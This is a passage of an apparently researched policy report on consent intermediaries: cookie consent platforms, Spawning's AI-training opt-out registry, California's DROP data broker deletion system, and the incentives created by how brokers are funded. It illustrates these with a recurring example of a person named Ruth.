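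The tests also differed in strictness. The ICO looked only at advertising cookies, while Tang and colleagues counted every kind a visitor could reject, such as those for analytics, and added up faults over ten visits. Counting more kinds of cookie can change whether a site passes. Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations* reports a later test by ALT Agency, a marketing agency, which found that most of the big UK sites it visited ran analytics and marketing cookies before visitors had made any choice. None of the ICO's three checks covers withdrawal, so a site could pass them all and still not tell its advertisers that a visitor had withdrawn consent.

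Californian law is technically harder to implement than British law, because a site may start tracking at once but has to detect GPC in time to treat visitors who send it differently. A British site must wait for consent, so it can hold back all its advertising scripts until the visitor clicks.

Enforcement probably explains most of the improvement within the UK. By January 2025 the ICO (2025) had raised concerns with 134 of the top 200 sites. It then wrote to the operators of failing sites, opened investigations where letters did not work, and issued 17 preliminary enforcement notices. It also persuaded the CMPs that serve nearly 80% of the top 500 sites to make the banners they supply compliant by default. By contrast, Kancherla and colleagues, who had no power to fine anyone, wrote to 23 companies about possible violations. Three expressed interest in improving and 14 never replied.

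California punishes violations through individual cases, such as a $1.2 million penalty for the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 and a $2.75 million settlement with Disney in 2026. It also joined Connecticut and Colorado in a 2025 investigative sweep, which *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) cites. A company in California has less reason than a top British site to expect a regulator to test its website and later retest it.

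The ICO assessed its own campaign, and its success may not extend far beyond the 1,000 sites on its list. *Just 14% of UK Gambling Sites Are GDPR Compliant on Cookies* (Tupikova, 2026) reports an audit of all 624 gambling websites licensed in Britain. The audit found manipulative design on 86% of consent banners. That is a broader test than the ICO's, but the audit also found no reject option on 24%, a fault that the ICO's own checks should catch. Many sites can evidently be made to respect a refusal, but they seem less likely to do so when nobody is checking them.

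### Who caused the failure

A client who finds a tracking cookie after a refusal needs to know whether the CMP or the website is at fault, because replacing the CMP won't help if the website's scripts aren't labelled.

| What the auditor finds | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|
| The stored string grants consent after a refusal | The CMP's software, or the website's settings for it |
| The string is right, but a rejected tracking script still runs | The website: it has not labelled the script, or it loads the CMP too late |
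| A cookie is missing from the banner's list | The CMP's scanner missed it, or the website never assigned it to a category |
| The advertiser receives no string | The website or CMP offers none, or the advertiser's script never reads it |
| The advertiser receives the refusal and tracks anyway | The advertiser, unless an exception in the law applies |

Tang and colleagues attribute most ignored rejections to websites that have installed the CMP's scripts incorrectly. They base this on the CMPs' documentation and on inspecting some sites by hand, so they cannot say what proportion of failures each party causes. Scanners that search a site for cookies can also miss content that loads only on certain pages, such as an embedded video. At least one large CMP, Cookiebot, charges more for scanning more pages, so a customer that pays for a smaller scan may get an incomplete list of cookies. The researchers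 do not excuse the CMPs and want them to provide clearer instructions and stronger safeguards against mistakes.

Google's dispute with webXray shows why the division matters. Google says it honours the opt-outs that websites pass on to it. Sites can do this through Google's Consent Mode, a setting that signals to Google's scripts whether the visitor has agreed. Privado AI's *How to comply with new rules for privacy assessments* reports that 40% of the Californian sites it examined left this setting on "granted" after a GPC opt-out. Privado AI sells a product that checks such settings, so it too has an interest in finding faults. But if the figure is even roughly right, Google could be honouring the opt-outs that websites send while still tracking many people who have opted out.

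That defence is weaker where the browser contacts Google directly. webXray recorded Google's servers receiving a request with the GPC header and replying with an instruction to set an advertising cookie, so Google cannot blame a website for failing to deliver the signal. Meta gives websites tracking code that, according to the audit, contains no check for GPC. A website could add the check itself, and webXray proposes a two-line fix. Pixel Envy suspects that some sites have made such changes, which would explain why the failure rates are below 100%.

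Responsibility for the failure is a legal question, but a client can reduce the risk in advance by checking that the intermediary can show the record it stored, the message it sent and the recipient's response, each with a timestamp. Without all three, the intermediary, the website and the recipient can blame one another, and the client can't tell who is right.

### What carries over to AI training

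The test used to check cookie banners' records would also work for a registry, with few changes. Before relying on a registry, Ruth or an organisation acting for her could enter a permission, change it to a refusal, and then look up the entry as a developer would. The cookie banner results suggest checking the switch to a refusal most carefully, since withdrawals caused more false records than first refusals did.

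Passing on a choice is harder for AI training than for advertising. An advertiser's script usually runs again on the next page Ruth opens, which gives the CMP another chance to pass on her answer. A developer may copy the gardening forum once and never return, or may get the posts from someone else's dataset. In either case, a signal on the forum's website cannot reach the developer. The intermediary would need to keep a list of everyone who had received Ruth's earlier answer, send each of them the new one, and keep a receipt.

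A correctly installed CMP can also stop a tracking script from running, but a registry cannot stop a training run.

The failure rates from cookie audits do not apply to AI training. One web page can load scripts from dozens of advertisers, and its owner may have configured each of them badly. A developer that consults a single register before training has fewer chances to make a mistake. It is also less likely to be caught, because training happens on its own computers, while cookie auditors control the browser in which the cookies appear. Ruth cannot tell from her browser whether a developer has removed her photos or ignored her refusal.

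Even in advertising, the browser shows only part of what happens. webXray could see Microsoft's cookie arrive but not what Microsoft then did with it, and much of their dispute is about that use. With AI training, the developer holds almost all the relevant evidence.

A regulator can ask for that evidence. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO, which ran the cookie campaign, has now obtained changes from ten AI developers. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* specifies that the companies "have made, or committed to make" changes to their data protection compliance. The ICO could check website operators' promises about cookies by loading each site again, but to check a promise about training data it would need access to the developer's records.

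## Check that recipients obey the register

A company that has received a refusal still has to act on it. Spawning, an AI start-up, ran a register of refused works that AI developers could choose to consult, but it could not punish those that did not. California fines data brokers that fail to process the requests in DROP, its register of deletion requests. Fines can give companies a reason to obey, but they do not make it easier to match a request to the right photo or person.

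### How Spawning's registry worked

Spawning designed its Do Not Train registry around the way developers collect images. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that an image dataset such as LAION-5B is a table that lists billions of image web addresses and captions, rather than the images themselves. A developer's software downloads each image directly from the server that stores it, so it usually never reads the robots.txt file of the site where the image appeared. LAION-5B also doesn't record which page an image came from, so the developer can't easily go back and check that file.

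Spawning therefore placed its check at the moment of download. Before fetching the images, the developer's software queries Spawning's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. The API returns the recorded permissions in large batches, and the software skips the addresses that rightsholders have refused. An artist's refusal can still take effect at the next download, even if it is entered years after the dataset was compiled, whereas a crawler that reads a robots.txt file only once misses any later changes to it.

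Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes the ways to register a work. The owner of a website could register its whole domain by emailing from an official address, which covered every file on the site, including those added later. People without a website could search LAION-5B with the tool Have I Been Trained? and select their own images. A browser extension let them register other files they came across, including those on sites they did not control. Spawning compared these methods to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but cover most of the sandwich when stacked.

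### One photo at five addresses

The registry's largest weakness is that it matches by web address. Suppose Ruth puts a photo of her garden on her own website and adds the domain to Spawning's registry. Copies of the photo are also on a social network, a friend's blog, a gardening magazine's website and a picture-sharing site. A dataset lists all five addresses. The developer's software checks them against the registry, skips Ruth's website and downloads the other four copies. The registry has worked as Spawning designed it, but the model still trains on the photo.

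Removing duplicates would not solve the problem. If the dataset's compiler keeps one of the five addresses at random, it has a four in five chance of keeping one Ruth has not registered. She could register the other four copies with the browser extension, but she would have to find them first. If she had an independent 80% chance of finding each one, she would find all four only about 41% of the time.

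A refusal attached to an address can also end up protecting the wrong picture. Spawning gives the example of an address that once led to a photo of a cactus and later leads to one of a platypus. The refusal now covers the platypus photo, while the cactus photo may have moved somewhere without protection.

Matching the item itself would avoid both errors. Software can recognize copies wherever they are by calculating a fingerprint from a picture's visual content and comparing it with the fingerprints of refused works. But Spawning wrote that there was no effective way to register an instruction never to use any image that looks exactly like a given one. A developer has to download a file before calculating its fingerprint, so the website pays for the traffic even if the developer discards the picture. The developer also has to decide how close a match must be, because a strict test misses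 cropped copies and a loose one catches similar photos by other people.

| What the register matches | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A web address | The file at that address | Every copy at another address |
| A domain | All files the site hosts, including later ones | Copies on other sites, and media the site embeds from elsewhere |
| A label inside the file | Copies that keep the label | Copies from which a site has removed the label, and older files that never had one |
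| A fingerprint of the picture | Copies anywhere, if nobody has changed them much | Heavily edited copies |

Labels inside files seem like a good compromise only if they stay with the picture, and some platforms remove them. Spawning tested C2PA manifests, a common kind of label that records where a file comes from and can also carry a refusal. It found that X and Pinterest both removed the manifests from posted pictures.

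### Eighty million refusals and a promise

By March 2023 Spawning had collected opt-outs for about 80 million images in LAION-5B, or about 1.4% of the dataset. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that people had entered just over 40,000 of these individually through Have I Been Trained? (about one in 2,000), and that the rest came through platforms such as ArtStation and large rightholders such as Shutterstock. The total is therefore poor evidence of how many artists had made a choice.

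Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, announced that it would respect these opt-outs when it trained version 3. TCAI, a group that campaigns for AI transparency laws, says that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, also agreed to honour the registry.

These are promises, and Open Future recorded Stability AI's before the training run it concerned. The company could have shown that it kept its promise by publishing the list of addresses it downloaded, or by letting an outsider compare that list with the registry. Without such a check, the artists had to take the company's word. A client of a similar registry can ask for the registry's query log, which should show which developers consulted it, on what dates and for how many addresses. The log would show if a developer never consulted the registry, but not whether a developer that did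 then left out the works whose owners had refused.

Spawning's registry no longer appears to work. Keller lists it as discontinued after Spawning apparently ceased operations in summer 2025. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile of the project, records a new feature on Have I Been Trained? as late as 14 September 2025, but describes the public site as under maintenance. The exact end date is uncertain, but the registry is not safe to rely on today.

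Refusals recorded with a small intermediary may stop having any effect if it disappears. If a developer's software queries a registry that has gone offline and treats the missing reply as the absence of a refusal, it will download everything, ignoring millions of refusals that nobody withdrew. An intermediary should be able to say what its recipients' systems do when it fails to answer, and who would take over its records if it closed.

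Spawning also proposed ai.txt, a file that website owners could publish to permit or refuse AI training. This method depended less on the company, since any developer could read the file without using Spawning's software. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a count by the news industry's technical standards body, found the file on only 4 of 502 news publishers' sites.

### Whether opt-outs can work at all

Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from Stability AI in 2023 over its view that training on copyrighted works is fair use, argues that no opt-out scheme can be fair to creators. He points out that rightsholders cannot opt out the copies of their work that other people have put online. He also argues that most people never learn they can opt out, so developers can't infer what they want from their silence. He thinks developers should get permission first.

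Spawning used the problem of copies to argue for a registry. Works often appear on sites that rightsholders don't control, so a robots.txt file can't protect them, but rightsholders can still register them with the browser extension. This is a good argument against relying on robots.txt alone, but it only partly answers Newton-Rex, because somebody still has to find every copy.

Spawning's case is stronger on how much work a common registry would save. It warned that without one, the largest developers would each choose their own procedure and make rightsholders apply separately to each, as Google and Meta had begun to do, while small developers and individual researchers would have no procedure. One registry that everybody consulted would spare artists most of that effort, but it would not help people who had never heard of it. Spawning reached far more works through deals with platforms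 than through individual artists, and in such deals the platform may decide instead of the artist.

Newton-Rex is right that an opt-out cannot guarantee that a work is kept out of training. A registry that developers obeyed could still be worth having for an artist whose portfolio is mostly on one website, since it would remove most of the copies from training. It would help Ruth much less, because her photos are on a social network and she may not know who has copied them.

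### What a willing developer has to interpret

Even a developer that wants to obey must work out what a refusal covers. In January 2026, Keller found several overlapping vocabularies and no common one. Some older ones let a rightsholder refuse generative AI training separately from other kinds of training, which would have come close to what Ruth wants. More recent ones have dropped this distinction, including Cloudflare's Content Signals and Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format for stating the terms on which AI companies may use a site.

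The IETF missed its August 2025 deadline for finishing its shared vocabulary. Publishers wanted a way to stay in search results while refusing AI-generated summaries of their pages. Developers that also run search engines replied that search now depends so heavily on AI that they could not offer one without the other. Members also disagreed about a general category covering all automated analysis. Some thought it would restrict legitimate uses, while others wanted it because generative AI had arrived before they could refuse it specifically.

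In December 2025, the European Commission opened a consultation to identify opt-out protocols that are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would be expected to respect those protocols. But the Commission based its list on a study from May 2025, so, as Keller points out, it included Spawning's registry and ai.txt, which had both ended, and left out Content Signals and RSL, which appeared later. Keller would rather have everyone agree on what the terms mean and leave several protocols in use. That agreement would help developers interpret an opt-out but would not make them check for one.

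Evidence on whether crawlers obey the existing signals is mixed. In 2025 Emily Wenger's group at Duke University changed the robots.txt instructions on the university's own sites and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less often when the instructions were stricter, and AI search crawlers were among those that rarely read the file. Signatories of the EU code have promised to use crawlers that follow robots.txt, which may improve compliance. The most common tool for downloading images, img2dataset, respects refusals that a server sends with a file, according to Spawning, but its user can switch this off. A server's operator can see from its logs that a bot fetched a forbidden page, but not what a developer did with a copy obtained elsewhere.

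Publishers have also sent legal opt-out requests to Common Crawl, which supplies web data to developers. Common Crawl (2025) published the full list of these requests in September 2025. Developers that never visit a publisher's site can learn of its refusal from such a list. But anyone with an older copy of the archive still has to check the list and remove the pages, and Common Crawl has since marked the announcement as obsolete.

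### How DROP finds a person

DROP began with a large advantage over Spawning's registry, because the law requires data brokers to receive DROP requests, and one request goes to all of them. In a presentation, two officials of the agency that runs DROP reported that more than 580 brokers had registered by mid-July 2026 and over 600 were active on the platform (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026, *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update*).

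A broker first downloads lists of scrambled identifiers. Under CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), an August draft that would amend the current rules, the broker then puts its own records into a standard form so that trivial differences in spelling do not prevent a match. It turns "Björn O'Connor-López" into "bjornoconnorlopez" and cuts a phone number to its last ten digits. It then hashes the records and looks for matches.

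An email address or phone number can produce a match on its own. A name is too common for that, so DROP combines it with a date of birth and a postal code. Writing H for the hashing algorithm and + for joining two codes end to end, the broker calculates

H( H(first name) + H(last name) + H(date of birth) + H(postal code) ).

If one of the four parts differs, the final code is completely different and the broker finds no match. Suppose Ruth lived in California and gave DROP her current email address, phone number and postal code. A broker that had bought a ten-year-old file, with her old address and an email account she has since closed, would not find her. It could follow every instruction, report finding no record, and go on selling the file.

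DROP can recognise Ruth only by her identifiers, just as Spawning's registry could recognise the photo at five addresses only by its location. She can improve her chances of a match by adding old email addresses and phone numbers, but CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) warns that results depend on what people enter and what brokers hold.

Advertising companies can often recognize a device without knowing its owner's name. About a third of the requests therefore include at least one identifier for a phone, a car or a television, according to Rosemblat and Andrusov. NAI (2026), an advertising industry body, has told the agency that its members find such identifiers difficult to match. Those members would have to do the matching, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but the problem is real because a television that a whole family uses does not identify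 one person.

The draft is cautious about shared identifiers. If Ruth requests deletion and a broker lists her and her sister under the same phone number, the broker must stop selling or sharing both women's data but need not delete either record. Her sister is therefore opted out without having asked.

DROP handles new data better than a one-time deletion would. After processing a request, the broker keeps a suppression list with just enough information to recognise the person again. The broker must check newly collected records against this list before selling them. If it buys a file next year that includes Ruth's current email address, it should catch her record without another request from her. Nothing comparable protects her from a developer that deletes her photo and later downloads another copy from a different web address.

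### What brokers report back

For each identifier, the broker sends the agency one of four answers, which are less informative than they seem. Ruth can look up the status of her request with an ID number from DROP.

| Status | What the broker has done | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Record deleted | Deleted at least some of the data linked to the identifier | Data that the law exempts |
| Record opted out of sale | Stopped selling the data of everyone who shares the identifier | All of the data |
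| Record exempted | Matched the person but deleted nothing | All of the data |
| Record not found | Found no match | Nothing, or a record under a different identifier |

"Record not found" is the hardest status to interpret. A broker would send it if it had no data on Ruth, listed her under an old address, or had a programming error. If a broker reports this status for far more people than similar brokers do, the agency would have a reason to investigate. Ruth can't make that comparison from her own results alone.

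According to WSGR, a law firm, brokers have 45 days to download the lists and another 45 to report back. A request that arrives just after a download could therefore wait about 90 days for an answer, during which the broker could sell the data again. Under the draft, Ruth must also wait at least 45 days before she can amend or cancel a request.

### Use, early compliance and fines

Use of DROP has grown quickly. Rosemblat and Andrusov counted more than 345,000 requests by 15 July 2026, containing 1.3 million identifiers. By 25 August more than 500,000 people had registered, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026). That is still well under 2% of the state's population, and Newton-Rex's point about awareness also applies here. White reports in *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* that only 20% of consumers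 in a survey by the agency had heard of DROP.

WSGR gives a much larger number of identifiers, more than 200 million. WSGR may be counting each identifier once for every broker that had downloaded it by early August. If about 180 brokers had each downloaded a list of 1.3 million identifiers, the total would be around 234 million.

The most quoted figure on compliance, reported by White, is that 30% of registered brokers had begun processing requests in the first week after 1 August, when the duty took effect. The other 70% were not yet breaking the law, because they had 45 days, until mid-September, to make their first download. By October, CalPrivacy was describing brokers in general as processing requests. A better measure would be the share that had downloaded the lists and reported back by the end of October, when the first full cycle ended. Rosemblat and Andrusov said in August that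 the agency would review the outcomes of the first 90 days.

Earlier signs suggested that some brokers might struggle. The agency offers a test version of DROP with invented data, which brokers can use before connecting their real systems. By mid-July, they had uploaded about 150 test reports. Even if each report came from a different broker, about three-quarters of the brokers on the platform had not tried the reporting step there two weeks before it became a legal duty. Some may have tested their systems in other ways.

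A broker that fails to process requests risks a fine of $200 per request per day, whereas an AI developer that ignored Spawning's registry risked some bad publicity. WSGR notes that the law currently gives brokers no time to correct a mistake before fines start. A broker that holds records on 10,000 people who have asked for deletion, and ignores them all, could owe $2 million a day. Even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that the agency would find out and impose the full amount, the expected fine would be $20,000 a day, probably more than the records would earn.

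The agency already fines brokers for failing to register on time. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* describes a company in Virginia that agreed to pay $36,400 and to honour DROP requests. The law also sets a rate of $200 a day for late registration, so the payment equals 182 days of fines. Late registration is easy to prove because the agency only has to compare a date with a public list, but it needs to see a broker's files to prove that the broker kept a record it should have deleted.

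### What the audits would add

From 2028, brokers must have an independent auditor examine their compliance every three years. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Updates and Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Audit Regulations* (2026) records that the agency formally proposed detailed audit rules on 13 November 2026 and will hold a hearing on 6 January 2027. The details may still change.

Under the August draft, the auditor would follow requests from download to final report and test each step, including the standardisation of records, the matching, the deletion and the suppression list. The auditor could not base the findings mainly on statements from the broker's managers or on the existence of a written policy, and would need evidence such as system logs and samples of records. The auditor also could not have helped to design the deletion system. These requirements are much stricter than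 anything Spawning could ask of developers, and they would test the step at which a correct refusal can fail to be matched to its record.

The audits have limits too, because the broker chooses the auditor and supplies the files. It could hide a database from the auditor, though an executive would have to certify under penalty of perjury that the auditor had full access. The first reports would not be due until 1 November 2028, more than two years after processing began, and the broker has to send its report to the agency only if the agency asks in writing. From 2029 the public register will show whether a broker has had an audit, but Ruth will not be able to tell from that alone how well the broker did.

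### What DROP leaves out

DROP doesn't cover information that a company collected directly from the person. A company that counts as a data broker because of data it bought may still keep the data its customers gave it. Ruth gave her photos to the social network herself, so a DROP request wouldn't cover them. It also wouldn't apply to a developer that scraped the gardening forum, because DROP binds only data brokers.

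A request also comes too late for data that a broker has already sold. The broker must delete its own records and instruct its contractors to do the same, but a customer who bought a copy usually isn't one of those contractors. If an AI developer bought Ruth's data in June and she signed up in July, the developer could keep it.

The public register gives Ruth a clue about such sales because it shows whether each broker reported sharing data with developers of generative AI in the past year. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that buys location data for a chatbot it is developing, and prompts the broker to consider whether its disclosure should include this customer. A false entry costs the broker $200 for each day it stays in the register, even if it was an honest mistake. The agency has already found brokers that gave wrong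 information, so a "no" deserves some caution. A "yes" means that the broker dealt with a developer, but Ruth may not learn which one, because brokers are required to disclose only the type of customer.

If she does find out, a new law will help her from January 2027. At present, a Californian business doesn't have to delete information it got from someone else. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) explains that the new law removes this exception, so Ruth could ask a developer to delete data it had bought from a broker, if the law covers that developer. She would have to send the request herself, because DROP delivers requests only to brokers.

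### What a fine can and cannot fix

A fine helps most with recipients that could obey the register but would rather not. It also gives companies a reason to keep records, since they may have to prove they complied. California can require every broker to take part because the duty to consult DROP comes from a law. Spawning had to persuade developers one by one, and those most willing to join were probably not the ones artists worried about most.

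To copy DROP for AI training, a state would need to add a fine to a registry like Spawning's, list developers, and require them to consult the registry before each training run. It would also need a reliable way to recognise works, because even a heavy fine would not help Ruth if the developer had checked all five addresses and correctly found only one refusal.

Badly drafted penalties could even reward poor matching. If a company pays only when it finds a record and fails to delete it, it has little reason to look hard. To counter this, the August draft requires brokers to apply any further standardisation that they know will produce more matches, and has auditors test the accuracy of the results. Anyone assessing a register should ask for similar test results, such as how many the register's method finds out of 100 people or works known to be in a recipient's files.

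## Ask who pays the intermediary

A fine reduces what a data user can gain by ignoring a refusal, but it doesn't change how the intermediary earns its money. Ruth (the principal) relies on a broker (the agent) whose interests may differ from hers and whose work she can't fully observe, which economists would call a principal-agent problem. She wants the broker to carry out her choice, but a developer who pays the broker may want more people to say yes. Ruth can't see how the broker words its questions to other members or how quickly it passes on refusals.

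### Where the money comes from

Websites pay CMPs, and those that carry advertising usually earn more when visitors accept tracking. Jha and colleagues noted that some CMPs therefore try to raise acceptance. One vendor's guide, Commanders Act's *How to improve your consent rate* (2026), draws on 2,391 CMP configurations and offers websites 12 recommendations. It reports that 69% of desktop visitors who answered a banner accepted, but that 47% of all desktop visitors gave no answer. That means only about 36% of all desktop visitors accepted. The guide presents the other visitors' silence as a problem that "can be fixed", although under the GDPR visitors who don't answer have not consented.

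Fees from AI developers would put a consent broker under similar pressure. The closest established examples are India's Account Aggregators, companies that ask a customer for consent and then pass her financial records from, say, her bank to a lender. Christopher's *Consent brokers* (2019) applied the term to them. By the end of March 2026, people had linked 284.6 million accounts to the network, and 989 institutions could request data through it, according to India's Department of Financial Services (2026).

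The aggregators' fees depend on people saying yes. The *FAQ* from Sahamati, the network's industry body, gives the unit of payment as a "successful data fetch per account", and a refusal leads to no fetch. The fee schedule, which so far covers deposit accounts, also includes a payment to the institution that supplies the records. Sahamati's *Committee on Pricing for Financial Information Providers (FIPs)* (2023) had explained that such a payment was being considered because data users were getting records at almost no cost, so their incentives did not match those of the suppliers. Paying the suppliers may correct this, but it also gives Ruth's bank a reason to prefer that she say yes.

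In practice a lender can steer a customer to a particular aggregator, though in principle the choice is hers. Setu's *Account Aggregator* page, which sells lenders a connection to several aggregators at once, advertises that it can "route every customer to the highest-converting AA". *Strategies to boost AA success rates* (2025), a set of slides from the industry body Sahamati, lists choosing the aggregator best suited to a higher success rate as one step in the process.

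A high conversion rate doesn't prove that an aggregator pressures people. Requests also fail because a bank's server is down or a login takes too long, and Setu's routing takes such faults into account. Borrowers also usually want their records to arrive. HyperVerge's *Pick the Right Account Aggregator* reports that about one in ten personal loans now goes through the network. AI training differs here because Ruth gets no loan in return for her photos. If developers chose a broker by its conversion rate, it would face the same commercial pressure, but its members would have much less to gain from agreeing.

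Some intermediaries earn money by selling people's data. Nielsen, which measures audiences and shopping habits, pays consumers for access to their browsing and purchase records. *The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) cites it as an example of a company that pays people directly, and models the intermediary's profit as what the buyer pays minus what the intermediary pays the people. If a buyer pays €10 for Ruth's records, the intermediary keeps whatever it doesn't pay her. A percentage commission would suit her better, since the intermediary would then gain from negotiating a higher price. But it would still have an incentive to get her to agree, because a 20% commission would earn it €2 if she did and nothing if she refused.

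Whether membership fees are safer depends on who the members are. Under Sahamati's *Member Fee Policy* (2025), aggregators, institutions that hold data and institutions that use it pay the annual fee. In June 2026 India's central bank recognised Sahamati as the network's self-regulator, according to Informist's *Sahamati Foundation named self-regulatory organisation for acct aggregators* (2026). Sahamati may police its members well, but if it doesn't, the people whose records pass through the network have no subscription to cancel. A broker funded by fees from people like Ruth would lose income when it disappointed them.

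An intermediary funded by grants also isn't paid each time someone agrees to share data. The Data Trusts Initiative, a British research programme, has supported pilot trusts this way. But grants run out, and if the funder judges success by the number of records shared, a trust that wants a second grant has a reason to encourage sharing.

Public funding can come from taxes or from a charge on the industry. California pays for DROP with fees from data brokers, the companies that DROP restrains. These fees are unlikely to create a conflict of interest, because the state sets them and a broker cannot move to a more lenient registry.

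### How much a dishonest question earns

Suppose a consent broker has 10,000 members, of whom 3,000 want to let a developer use their data, and the developer pays €2 for each yes. If the broker asks fairly, it earns €6,000. If it makes refusing tedious, it might get 6,000 yeses and earn €12,000, although at least half of those members did not want to agree. A difference that large is plausible. Jha and colleagues, two of whom work for a consent management platform, found that over 60% of users refused when they could do so in one click, whereas about 90% accepted when refusing took more than one.

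If the broker cares only about money, it has a reason to be honest only when the expected penalty for the slanted question exceeds €6,000. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of getting caught, which includes any fine and the income lost when members leave. If the chance is 5%, the cost has to exceed €120,000.

A flat fee would remove the broker's gain from the slanted question, which would still carry some risk, because the developer would pay €8,000 however the members answered. However, this works only if the developer can't replace the broker. If a rival charged the same €8,000 and delivered 6,000 yeses, the developer would pay about €1.33 per person instead of €2.67, so it would have good reason to switch.

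| How the developer pays | Fair question, 3,000 yeses | Slanted question, 6,000 yeses | Gain from slanting |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 per yes | €6,000 | €12,000 | €6,000 |
| Flat fee, and the broker keeps the contract | €8,000 | €8,000 | €0 |
| Flat fee, and the developer hires whoever delivers more | €0 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

In this example, the flat fee makes dishonesty more tempting than the payment per yes did, because an honest broker loses the whole contract. The market for CMPs has a similar problem. Cookiebot charges by pages scanned, so it earns no more from a yes than from a no, but it still has to attract websites that can compare acceptance rates.

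An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing both how auditors are chosen and how they are paid can help. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants that normally chose and paid their own auditors. Under that system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. A separate agency also repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy.

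Auditors of these plants were 80% less likely to report false compliance, and the plants then polluted less. Some auditors worked in both groups, and they also reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The researchers introduced all the changes together and could not separate their effects, so a flat fee alone might have achieved little. A consent broker also differs from an auditor because it can influence the answers it reports.

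The equivalent for an AI registry would be to pay brokers from a common fund and bar developers from choosing among them. Somebody would also have to recontact a random sample of members and ask whether the recorded answer was what they wanted. Without these safeguards, a client can at least ask what share of the broker's income depends on people agreeing, and which customers could leave if fewer did. Under California's planned audits of data brokers, each broker would choose its own auditor, as in the old Gujarat system.

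### When other people's consent weakens a refusal

Even an honest broker that asks each member separately can leave its members worse off, because data about one person helps a company predict others. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this effect, called a data externality, lowers the price of data and leads people to share too much.

Their model can be applied to Ruth and her sister. Suppose a company wants to predict each woman's risk of an inherited disease. Before it has any data, its uncertainty about each of them is 1, measured as the average squared error of its best guess. Ruth's health records are an imperfect guide to her risk and would reduce the uncertainty about her to 0.5. Now suppose the correlation between the sisters' risks is 0.9, a deliberately high figure. If only her sister shares her records, the uncertainty about Ruth falls by 0.9²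 ÷ 2 = 0.405, to 0.595, although Ruth has agreed to nothing. If Ruth then shares hers as well, it falls by a further

0.595² ÷ (1 + 0.595) = 0.222.

Ruth's refusal would have protected 0.5 units of privacy if her sister had also refused. Once her sister has agreed, it protects only 0.222.

Suppose each sister values her privacy at €200 per unit, while the company gains only €100 from a unit of information. The sisters then lose more from any sale than the company gains, so ideally there would be no sales. The company can't profitably buy from Ruth alone, because she would want €100 for records that are worth €90.50 to the company, including what they reveal about her sister. But if each sister expects the other to sell, each will accept about €44. The company then pays €89 in total for information worth €125. Each sister receives €44 for a loss of privacy worth €125, so each is €81 worse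 off than if neither had sold.

At those prices, it could also have been stable for both sisters to refuse. If Ruth expected her sister to refuse, she would turn down €44, and her sister would do the same if she expected Ruth to refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the company can bring about the outcome it prefers. An intermediary that negotiated for both sisters could insist that both refuse, which is an advantage of a data trust over a broker that asks each person separately.

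The effect is weaker between people who are less alike. With a correlation of 0.5, the price of Ruth's records would fall by only 18%. But small effects can add up when many people share. Bergemann and colleagues calculated that an intermediary has to pay each person only for what her data adds once everyone else has shared. If 999 customers' records explain 79.9% of the variation in what people would pay for a product, and the thousandth customer raises this to 80%, her payment depends on that 0.1 percentage point. As the number of customers grows, the intermediary can capture the whole value of the information.

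Other people's sharing can also help Ruth. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of health data that contains the same error for everyone. Pooling the data reveals the error, so each person learns more about her own needs. An intermediary that persuaded everyone to refuse would prevent this, so a high refusal rate is no better a measure of an intermediary's honesty than a high consent rate.

Neither model deals with AI training. A general image generator would hardly change without Ruth's photos, so a developer would have little reason to offer her much for them. But a generator can't learn to reproduce Ruth's face from photos of strangers. If a developer wants it to do that, her refusal keeps most of its value unless her sister gives the developer the photo she took of Ruth.

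Competition between companies doesn't reliably solve the problem, and can make it worse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The researchers propose a mediator that collects everyone's data and, before passing any of it on, mathematically removes whatever the sharers' records reveal about people who refused. But the mediator would need the refusers' data to do this, so Ruth would have to hand over her records to keep them private. The researchers concede that the scheme works only if the mediator is "fully reliable and trusted".

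### Whether a duty of loyalty would help

Jack Balkin, a US law professor, would deal with conflicts of interest by giving companies such as Facebook and Google legal duties towards their users. These would be similar to the duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that doctors, lawyers and accountants have towards the people they serve. Balkin calls such companies "information fiduciaries".

Khan and Pozen's *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* objects that these companies' directors already owe duties to shareholders. If a feature harms users but raises advertising revenue, loyalty to users would require the directors to remove it, while shareholders would want them to keep it. Khan and Pozen think the proposal would cure "at most a small fraction" of the problems with online platforms, and would weaken either directors' duties to shareholders or the principles of fiduciary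 law. Piety's *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries* agrees, because these companies sell users' attention to advertisers, a second customer that a doctor normally doesn't have.

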